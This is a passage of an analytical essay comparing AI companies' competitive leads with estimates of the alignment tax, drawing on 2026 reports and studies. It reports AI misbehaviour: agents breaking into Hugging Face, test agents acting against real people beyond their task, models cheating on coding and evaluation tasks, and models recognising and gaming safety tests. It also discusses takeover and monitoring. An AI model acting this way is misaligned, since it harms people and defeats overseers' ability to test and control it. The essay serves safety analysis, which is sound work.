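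These two figures don't fit the usual conversion, since 8 points at 14 points a year is about seven months. The four-month figure measures how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. Closed models seem to have gained the 8 points since then at about 2 a month, well above the longer-term rate. Open-weight developers will need about four months to gain the same 8 points if they speed up as well, or seven if they continue at the older rate. Since L is the time a rival would need from now, the backward-looking figure understates the lead whenever the leader has recently sped up and its rival has not.

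The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this comparison overlaps with the previous one. It suggests that the lead over China in early 2026 was closer to four months than seven on Epoch AI's index, because China's best model must be at least as good as its best open-weight model. The seven-month average includes earlier years when the gap was wider.

Open-weight models pose a safety problem that closed Chinese models do not, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Until recently, this took considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. A closed developer's safeguards can therefore keep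 a dangerous capability from becoming widely available only until open-weight models catch up.

### Why a company can spend less than its measured lead

The lead a company can count on is usually smaller than the measured one, partly because the company knows its own unreleased models but not its rivals'. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3, or 9.9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. At OpenAI's recent pace, that looks like a lead of about seven months, but it compares Anthropic's private model with OpenAI's public one. If OpenAI's unreleased model is two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, as its loss suggests, the lead is five months, or three if reinforcement learning has added another two months.

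Companies have good reasons not to resolve this uncertainty. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. A leader that wants to be confident of staying ahead has to plan around a low estimate of its lead rather than an average one.

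Copying can also shorten a lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic was calling for tighter export controls at the time, so it had a reason to stress the threat.

Theft can end a lead more suddenly, because a rival that steals the parameters of the leader's best model has the same model that day. A nine-month lead with a one-in-three chance of theft is worth six months on average, but the company will end up with either nine months or almost nothing. Using part of the lead to improve security can therefore protect the rest.

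A difference in compute can lengthen or shorten the time a rival needs to catch up with the leader. Suppose a company is four months ahead, measured by its own rate of progress, and its rival has equal labour but twice as much compute for research. By the formula Tadepalli uses, the rival does research about 37 per cent faster, so it needs only 2.9 months to reach the leader's present position, and the four-month figure overstates the lead.

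The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Smuggling reduces the difference, but probably not by much. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and agrees with him.

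A company acting alone can delay for safety only as long as its lead over its closest competitor without being overtaken. If Anthropic took six months to work on safety because Chinese developers were nine months behind, OpenAI would probably pass it long before the Chinese developers did.

The table below gives rough leads for Anthropic, whose Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring released model on both indices in November 2026. The plausible ranges are judgements based on the evidence above and on the assumption that nobody steals a model.

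| Rival | Measured lead, in months | Plausible L, in months | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2–4, between released models | 0–5 | Noisy tests and unreleased models on both sides |
| Google DeepMind | A few at most, by Amodei's general estimate | 0–6 | No published loss curve |
| Best Chinese developer | 7 on average from 2023 to 2025, range 4–14 | 3–9 | A smaller gap in 2026, and copying |
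| Best open-weight model | 4 looking back, or 7 at the older rate of progress | 4–9 | Closed developers' unreleased models add two or three months |

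## How much aligning far more capable AI is expected to cost

Whether a lead of a few months gives a developer enough time for safety work depends on the alignment tax for AI systems far more capable than today's. Nobody can observe that tax yet, and current spending is a poor guide to it, since today's models may be safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do serious harm.

### Why current spending is not the price of safety

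In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

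Anthropic's argument also starts from what the models can't do. The first of its eight claims is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act against the company without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. But if one did, the company thinks its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

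The alignment tax may have to rise as models become more capable, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 1 per cent chance that it would be able to, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.1 per cent. If a later model has a 90 per cent chance of being able to, and nothing else changes, the risk is 9 per cent. To bring it back to 0.1 per cent, the company's alignment training and safeguards would together have to reduce the risk by a further factor of 90. So even if spending 6 per cent of research compute on safety was enough for Anthropic's models of July 2026, it may be far too little for their successors.

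The protection that comes from limited capabilities may already be weakening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of Anthropic's private data, METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

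### The case for a low tax

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* that existing methods can probably align early AGI, meaning systems about as good as human experts in at least some important fields.

Bowman did not expect anyone to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt would work. Instead, a developer would train the model by existing methods and then check it for misalignment in about half a dozen largely independent ways, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If the developer found a problem, it would look for the rough cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Any one check would be unreliable, but Bowman expected that no model at this level could evade all of them at once.

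The argument relies on experience with current models. By 2025, companies had deployed them widely without discovering any deep conflict with what the developers intended. Bowman knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing. For example, when Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found them cheating on programming tasks and partly fixed this by adjusting the training. Bowman expected human-level AI researchers to differ from current models more in degree than in kind.

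The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents weakens this evidence, but it also fits Bowman's expectation that people can usually detect misalignment before it does irreversible damage.

Bowman hypothesised that a reasonably small number of attempts would be enough, but gave no figure in months. The delay depends on how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt takes two weeks, and half of attempts produce an aligned model, 49 per cent produce a misaligned model that fails the checks, and 1 per cent produce a misaligned model that passes them. The developer would then need about two attempts on average. The extra attempt would delay it by about two weeks, and the model that passes would have about a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned.

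Now suppose that alignment is harder, and only 5 per cent of attempts produce an aligned model, while 1 per cent still produce a misaligned model that passes. The developer needs about 17 attempts and loses about seven months. The model that finally passes has a 17 per cent chance of being misaligned, because each additional attempt gives a deceptive model another chance to pass. The method therefore takes longer and is less reliable when alignment is harder.

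Bowman recognised that repeating the process could undermine the checks. A developer with excellent and varied checks might be able to repeat it thousands of times, but with only two or three checks, even a handful of repetitions could lead to failure. Bowman also acknowledged that aligning a human-level model might be enormously slow and expensive, in which case the plan would work only if competition and regulation left developers enough time.

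*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, a post from 2023, claims more directly that the alignment tax is low. One of its plans, from the researcher Steve Byrnes, suits AI systems with a "critic", a component that scores how well things are going and so determines what the system pursues. The developer asks the system to think about human flourishing, freezes it, and sets the critic to give high scores to whatever is active inside the system at that moment. The other plan is for agents built on language models. The developer states the goals in ordinary language and builds the agent to act on them and review its own plans.

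The post gives two reasons for expecting a low tax. Both plans apply to types of AI that companies were likely to build anyway, so nobody would have to start a separate project, and neither needs much extra design work or compute. If the tax is low enough, most developers might adopt such methods voluntarily. But the post doesn't claim that the tax for adequate safety would be low. The plans would mainly produce an initial, loose alignment, which might not last in a system that keeps learning and modifying itself. The post puts the chance of disaster at around 50 per cent even if the plans are as good as they look.

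### Months or a few years

By Yudkowsky's 2017 estimate, the tax depends on the length of the project. If a careless project would take N months, the minimum tax in months is

T = the smaller of N / 2 and 24

For a better than one-in-four chance of success, a 10-month project needs an alignment tax of at least 5 months, which is the longest lead Anthropic could plausibly have over OpenAI. An 18-month project needs at least 9 months, the top of the plausible range for Anthropic's lead over China. For projects of four years or more, the minimum stays at 24 months. Most people would want better odds, which would presumably require a larger tax.

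Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because researchers now have something useful to study. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so he thinks slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This is a good reason to think a month of alignment research is worth more now than it was in 2023. It doesn't show that an extra year or two would be enough, and Amodei doesn't say it would.

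The extra time would also be hard to get. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If that counts as a critical level of capability, delaying it by one or two years would mean slowing progress to between a fifth and a half of its former pace.

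Greenblatt treats safety as a matter of degree that depends on how much time and effort developers put into it. Plan A, the international plan, would allow ten years for heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in capabilities. In Plan C, the leading company spends its two to nine months on misalignment and then quickly hands further AI development over to AI systems, possibly in a "janky" way. In Plan D, a small team tries to get useful safety research out of the AI and prepare for a handover that is plausibly safe. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated safety effort.

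Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These periods therefore show how much time each level of political will might make available, not how much adequate safety needs. Ten years would be roughly enough for someone who accepts a 7 per cent risk, but too short for someone who wants the risk below 1 per cent. Greenblatt nevertheless thought that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

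*Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap* covers a plan designed around Plan C, and describes misaligned takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even if the leader is willing to slow down for several months. The leader also can't use its whole lead before handing the work over to AI systems, because those systems will need some of it to proceed carefully too.

The timing of the tax matters as well as its size. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a plan for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Until AI makes software research about three times as fast, Magma avoids safety work that would slow it by more than about 5 per cent. A slowdown of that size lasting three years would shorten its lead by 1.8 months. The reasons given are that early models pose little extreme risk, that slowing down alone probably wouldn't make rivals slow down, and that better models help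 with safety research. Once AI has sped up research that much, the plan treats slowing down substantially as probably worthwhile. Magma could then try to automate research safely, join a coordinated pause of perhaps more than four months, or deliberately let its rivals overtake it. A developer following this plan might therefore appear to face a very small tax until shortly before the tax became very large.

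### Many years, or no affordable price

The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland, writing for the group, disagreed with Amodei's apparent view that a slowdown within the United States could achieve this. The group doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), even with AI systems helping with the research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, the group concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement. It would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, it would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

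The AI Futures Project asks for more safety than Amodei does. It wants a very small risk and high confidence, while Amodei says a year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk. Both estimates could be correct, since a reduction from 30 to 10 per cent would fit Amodei's words but fall far short of what the group wants.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied AI risk since the 2000s, hold the most pessimistic position. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody, whoever built it. Developers train an AI without designing its goals, so they can't be sure what goals it will have. They also can't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky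 and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt. They think a ten-month lead wouldn't make a company any safer, because it still couldn't align a superintelligence in the time available.

Their argument is strongest on irreversibility, because developers can learn little about a failure that nobody survives from a hundred recoverable failures with weaker models. It is less convincing as a reason to think alignment research on weaker models will be useless, particularly if those models can do some of the research. But even a moderate chance that they are right makes the average estimate of the tax much larger than the typical one.

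### The estimates beside the leads

All these estimates are judgements rather than measurements, because nobody has aligned a superintelligent AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to game the tests.

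The table compares each estimate with Anthropic's plausible leads of 0 to 5 months over OpenAI and 3 to 9 months over the best Chinese developer.

| Estimate | Added time | What the time would buy | Covered by the lead over OpenAI? | Covered by the lead over China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* | Close to none | An initial, loose alignment | Yes | Yes |
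| Bowman | No figure; a few more training attempts | Probable alignment of AI at about human-expert level | Probably | Probably |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | At least half the project's length, or 24 months if less | A better than one-in-four chance of success | Only for projects under 10 months | Only for projects under 18 months |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | A quick and possibly janky handover to AI | In part | Mostly |
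| Amodei | 12–24 months | A greatly reduced risk | No | No |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | 12–36 months | Concentrated safety work | No | No |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | About 120 months | A 7 per cent risk of AI takeover | No | No |
| Lifland | Many years | A very small risk | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Longer than any available lead | Survival | No | No |

Amodei's estimate is moderate for this debate, but it is longer than any lead Anthropic plausibly has over either rival. A single company's lead is long enough only for the taxes near the top of the table, and those would use up most of it. Even if the leading American companies slowed down together, their lead over China would be too short for an extra year unless China slowed down too, whether by choice or because of American policy.

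Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly writes that Anthropic as a whole looks good to people who think the alignment problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone.

### Why the estimates differ

#### Whether current methods carry over

Much of the disagreement is about whether methods that work on current models will work on far more capable ones. Bowman and the AI Futures Project are closer on this than their estimates suggest, because Bowman's argument covers only early AGI. Once AI reasons substantially better than people, Bowman expects alignment with existing methods to become harder, and AI might get around checks in ways no human tester would have thought of.

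Anthropic's case for the safety of its current models relies partly on its experience with earlier ones. That is reasonable when each generation is only a little more capable than the last, but the *Risk Report* also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale. Small doubts also add up over many generations. If alignment methods have a 99 per cent chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, they have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten generations. At 95 per cent per generation, that chance falls to about 60 per cent. Small differences in researchers' confidence about the next model can therefore lead to large disagreements about superintelligence.

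#### Whether failures give warning

A developer that gets clear warnings only has to fix the problems that actually arise. Suppose a system has ten possible faults, each takes a month to prevent, and only two are real. If harmless early failures reveal those two, the tax is two months. If the first sign of either would be a catastrophe, the developer has to prevent all ten, and the tax is ten months. The developer's lead might be long enough for two months of work but not ten, even though the system has the same faults in both cases.

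*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises Google's safety plan for depending on several conditions. AI would have to improve without unexpectedly large jumps. Google or somebody else would have to know which level of capability is dangerous and have tests that can draw out dangerous abilities. Once those abilities appeared, there would also have to be enough time left to work out what to do about them.

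The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that failures do give warning, since it did little economic damage and OpenAI paused model training in response. But the agents involved acted conspicuously. A model that recognises when people are testing it may behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, a long period without alarming results could mean either that the model is aligned or that the tests no longer detect misalignment.

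#### How much of the work AI can do

Suppose that aligning superintelligent AI needs W months of research at the pace of unaided people. If AI can do a share a of that work k times as fast, and people have to do the rest themselves, one after the other, the time needed is

T = W × (1 − a + a / k)

Suppose the research would take people ten years, so that W is 120, and AI works 20 times as fast. If AI can do 99 per cent of the work, the research takes about 7 months, which might just fit within a lead over China. If it can do 90 per cent, the research takes about 17 months, in the middle of Amodei's range. If it can do only half, the research takes more than five years. So people could agree that alignment is a ten-year problem and still disagree about whether a leading company has time to solve it.

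Making the AI faster helps very little once people are the bottleneck. If people do half the work, even infinitely fast AI would cut the total time only from 63 months to 60. People may have to do a large share of the work, because somebody has to decide which questions matter and check the answers. *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap* gives this as a reason not to keep building smarter AI before the handover. Developers would have to limit the AI's progress until people understood its research well enough to be sure it was correct.

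The saving from using AI to do the research also depends on having aligned that AI. Bowman gave this as the main reason to focus on early AGI. If those systems are misaligned, the developer loses much of the help it was counting on if it knows, and may use up its whole lead on sabotaged research if it doesn't.

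## How the tax changes as AI becomes more capable

The alignment tax will probably change as AI becomes more capable, so a lead that covers it today may be too short in two years. Some people expect developers to solve alignment and then stop spending on it, while others expect them to spend a steady share of their resources on safety forever. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats both as special cases of a more general curve relating the tax to AI capability.

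### Safety tax functions

A safety tax function gives the safety investment needed at each level of capability. Capability and safety have no common natural unit, so Cotton-Barratt measures both by the work that goes into them, in dollars or researcher-months. The tax is S / C, where S is the total safety investment needed by a given point and C is the total capability investment up to that point. If a system took $10 billion of capability work and needs $1 billion of safety work, the tax is 10 per cent.

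The invented figures below show the safety investment needed for three kinds of problem, in billions of dollars, with the tax in brackets.

| Capability investment so far | Problem solved once | Permanent cost | Temporary peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (10%) | 0.1 (10%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 100 | 1 (1%) | 10 (10%) | 200 (200%) |
| 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) | 100 (10%) | 250 (25%) |

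Fire-resistant building materials are close to a permanent solution, because they also work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Computer security needs continual work, because every advance in computing opens new ways to attack. Many problems have a lasting solution that brings a continuing burden. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they make every message slightly longer.

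An ordinary graph would squash the first two rows of the table into a corner. Cotton-Barratt therefore uses log-log axes, on which steps of equal length multiply the amount by the same factor, such as ten. Since log S = log C + log (S / C), a constant tax is a straight line at 45 degrees. A steeper line means the tax is rising, and a flat one means developers need no further safety investment. Cotton-Barratt then redraws the graph with the tax on the vertical axis, so that a constant tax becomes a horizontal line and a temporary peak becomes a hill.

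There is a general reason to expect the tax to rise and then fall as AI becomes more capable. A technology too weak to hurt anyone needs almost no safety work. Once researchers have nothing important left to discover about it, the tax settles at whatever it costs to run the technology safely. Between those points, developers also have to pay for safety research. Cotton-Barratt allows that the tax could peak several times, or never exceed its final level if researchers finish the safety work early.

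Each curve also assumes an acceptable level of risk, and the curve is lower for a developer that tolerates more risk. The curves for different risk levels are probably far apart for AI, which is one reason estimates of the total tax range from almost no time to many years. They are close together for a well-understood technology, because extra safety mostly means adding backups.

### Why the peak matters more than the average

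Cotton-Barratt guesses that whether people can coordinate to pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and the level at which the tax finally settles. Paying should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1 per cent, but it would take very serious coordination if safety at some point needs a thousand times as much investment as capability.

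The invented company is 10 months ahead of its rival and will spend up to 5 of those months on safety. It builds five generations of models. Between generations, its larger supply of chips lets it regain the lead it has used, but its lead never exceeds 10 months because the rival copies it. If every generation needs 3 months of safety work, the company can do all of it each time.

Now suppose that the five generations need 1, 1, 11, 1 and 1 months. The average is still 3 months, but the third generation needs more than twice as many months as the company is willing to spend. Even if the company spent its whole lead, the rival would pass it a month before the work was finished. The generations that need only one month don't help, because the company can't save up the months it didn't use.

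The company could manage the full 11 months of delay if it could spread them over three generations, as 4, 4 and 3, but a sudden peak leaves no time for this. Cotton-Barratt also notes that some kinds of safety research may only make sense once AI has reached a particular level, so some of the work may be impossible to do early. The length of the peak matters too, because rivals or governments might tolerate one exceptional delay of 11 months, but three in a row would take nearly three years.

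A sudden peak in the tax also strains budgets. In the table, raising capability investment from $10 billion to $100 billion requires another $199 billion of safety investment, so safety takes 69 per cent of all new spending over that stretch, up from 10 per cent over the previous one. A company can't easily turn most of its capability researchers into safety researchers within a few months.

Faster progress may also shorten the developer's lead by the time the tax peaks, while fixed delays such as a long safety test would still take just as long.

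### When the tax might peak

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argued that the tax probably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning better than people at research and strategic planning but not overwhelmingly so. Cotton-Barratt was not very confident about this and invited others to argue for a different peak.

The argument begins with AI that is about as good as people at research and planning. Such systems have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. They would struggle to gain power of their own, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, since that takes an enormous amount of compute. They might try to steer the company that built them, but the company can watch for signs of this and has the power to stop them.

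Events in 2026 suggest that the tax will be larger in this period. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise inside a company long before it releases a model. For example, a misaligned model might start running outside the company's control or try to poison its successor.

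Neither source shows that current systems could cause an existential catastrophe. But Cotton-Barratt's low estimate for this period relies on companies monitoring their own models closely, and that monitoring is part of the tax. A model that corrupted its successor would also do most of its damage later, when AI is more dangerous. Developers may therefore need to spend more on early systems than their direct danger would justify.

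Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to have fallen by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. He thinks there is surely some way to build a mind that thinks usefully and safely, and that once developers know how, they will need less oversight to keep it safe. He also thinks moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory by then. A lower tax is plausible once the technology is mature, but a safe design could exist without anyone finding it in time. The theory would also be only as trustworthy as the AI systems that produced it.

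Will Aldred questioned this part of the argument in a comment on Cotton-Barratt's essay. Aldred gave a 30 to 40 per cent chance that a superintelligence trying to do what people want would by default be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing an existential catastrophe through philosophical mistakes. Models improve fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong, and philosophy has few such answers.

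Cotton-Barratt replied that building safe AI requires a weaker skill: reasoning well about factual questions that nobody can yet test, such as whether a new AI would do something its users would regard as terrible. Developers could select for this skill using toy problems whose answers they know.

The reply makes the problem smaller but may not solve it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't directly measure whether skill on problems with known answers carries over to problems that people can't judge.

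The period in between is dangerous partly because AI will probably automate research unevenly. It may do some kinds of research far better than people while remaining much less useful for others. Capability research could speed up more than safety research, which would raise the tax. The opposite could also happen, but capability research probably has the advantage because its results are easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt expects this advantage to fade as AI gets better at judging research without simple measures. People should also agree more by then about which methods are dangerous, which would make it easier to coordinate on a high tax. Evidence from 2026 supports the advantage of capability research more than it supports the argument's other premises.

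### What lowers the tax

AI can already do some safety research cheaply. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model trained a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Scores ranged from 0, if the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

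In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, applied the approach to ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. Experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

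The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The methods may also have reduced performance. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. A performance tax may therefore have offset some of the saving in research costs.

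A method that developers can reuse also lowers the tax for later models. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. The best method from the April experiment was less reliable. On tasks the agents had not worked on, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale.

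To get past the peak, developers will probably need each generation of AI to help align the next. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced around 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Aligning a model with a larger lead in capability could be much harder.

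Developers don't have to repeat work that others have published. Anthropic released the code and data from its April experiment, and in June the AI Security Institute released parts of the software it used for its tests.

### What raises the tax

#### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so developers have to pay for more realistic tests or other evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this effect from a model's internal workings. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

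peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the change in one test that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began by stating that the test measured how agents behave, the rate fell to 7 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1's rate barely moved, from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single test, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a developer that saw only the 7 per cent could think the problem was a fifth of its real size.

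*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models studied behaved less safely in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a wrong description of the purpose moved its results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

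Testing errors in either direction add to the tax. If a test makes a model look safer than it is, the developer has to find the danger some other way, and if it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, the developer may spend months fixing a problem that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A company that trusts its fixed tests less will need more monitoring and more audits.

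Rivals face this cost too if they test their models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. If Chinese developers respond with equally expensive testing, the added cost won't reduce an American company's lead over them.

#### Work that people cannot check

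Capability researchers can train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know what an AI would do if it could cause serious harm, but they can't safely test this by giving it the chance. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they must therefore rely on indirect evidence, which people are often bad at judging.

Using AI for alignment research could make mistakes harder to find, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. When developers train an AI on people's approval of its work, they remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they don't. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would, or produce more work than reviewers can read. Bowkis and colleagues cite test results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

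Additional safety studies may also add little evidence if they share assumptions. Suppose that ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 20 per cent if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions, so a developer may have to pay for different methods and reviewers to get much stronger evidence than a single study provides.

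Chen and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by choosing failures that researchers can already measure. The title of another version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reflects that choice better. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Such cheating would be harder to spot without an objective score to check against.

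#### Faster development

Faster development leaves less time to fix problems before the next model arrives. Anthropic gives this as a reason to automate alignment research, so that the research can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, Moon (2026) reported OpenAI's September statement that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

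Some safety research can't speed up as easily as capability research. Each method in Chen and colleagues' main experiments took about 30 minutes to train, so the agents could try many within two days. More serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each trial took three days, 150 trials run five at a time would take three months.

Safety testing can also be dangerous enough to need its own safeguards. After its agents acted against real people, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Most testing could not resume until late September or early October. A developer waiting for such a test when progress is fast could lose a good part of its lead.

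### Lowering the tax or paying it

Research that lowers the tax can help whichever company is ahead. If a single developer pays the tax instead, the most capable AI is safe only while that developer leads.

Suppose company A would spend up to 5 months on safety if it were leading, company B would spend only 1, and each is equally likely to lead. If the alignment tax is 4 months, the leader will accept it only if the leader is A. Persuading A to spend up to 8 months makes no difference, because A would already accept 4. If research cuts the tax to 1 month, either company would accept it. But if research cuts the tax only to 2 months, B still won't accept it, so even a large reduction may not change what the less careful company does.

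A safety method lowers the alignment tax for everyone only if it is published in a form that rivals can use. A technique that works only with one company's models mainly helps that company. Publishing also carries a risk, since a rival could presumably put the same automated researchers to work on capability tests. Even so, a company that is ahead loses less of its lead by sharing a safety method than by waiting alone, because a rival that adopts the method takes on the same delay.

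### Whether developers will spend the savings on speed

If the tax falls from 4 months to 1, a developer can use the 3 months it saves to reduce the risk further or to build more capable models sooner. Economists call the second response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more "intensely". According to a summary of later research quoted by Econlib, a 2010 study of NASCAR racing found that compulsory head-and-neck restraints almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased.

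A company might use safety research to build more capable AI instead of reducing risk. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and new research halves the risk at every level of capability. It could build the system it had planned at a risk of 2.5 per cent, or a more capable one at 5 per cent. The research could even increase the risk. If the company had refused to build a powerful system at a risk of 10 per cent but agrees to build it at 5 per cent, the risk from that system rises from zero to 5 per cent.

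The main reply is that a lower alignment tax lets a company speed up only if safety concerns were holding it back. A company that is already going as fast as its chips and staff allow can't go faster. OpenAI's remark about maximum speed suggests that the industry was not holding back much in September 2026, although OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's later six-week delay are exceptions. The objection will become stronger if companies hold back more as the danger grows, which is most likely around the peak.

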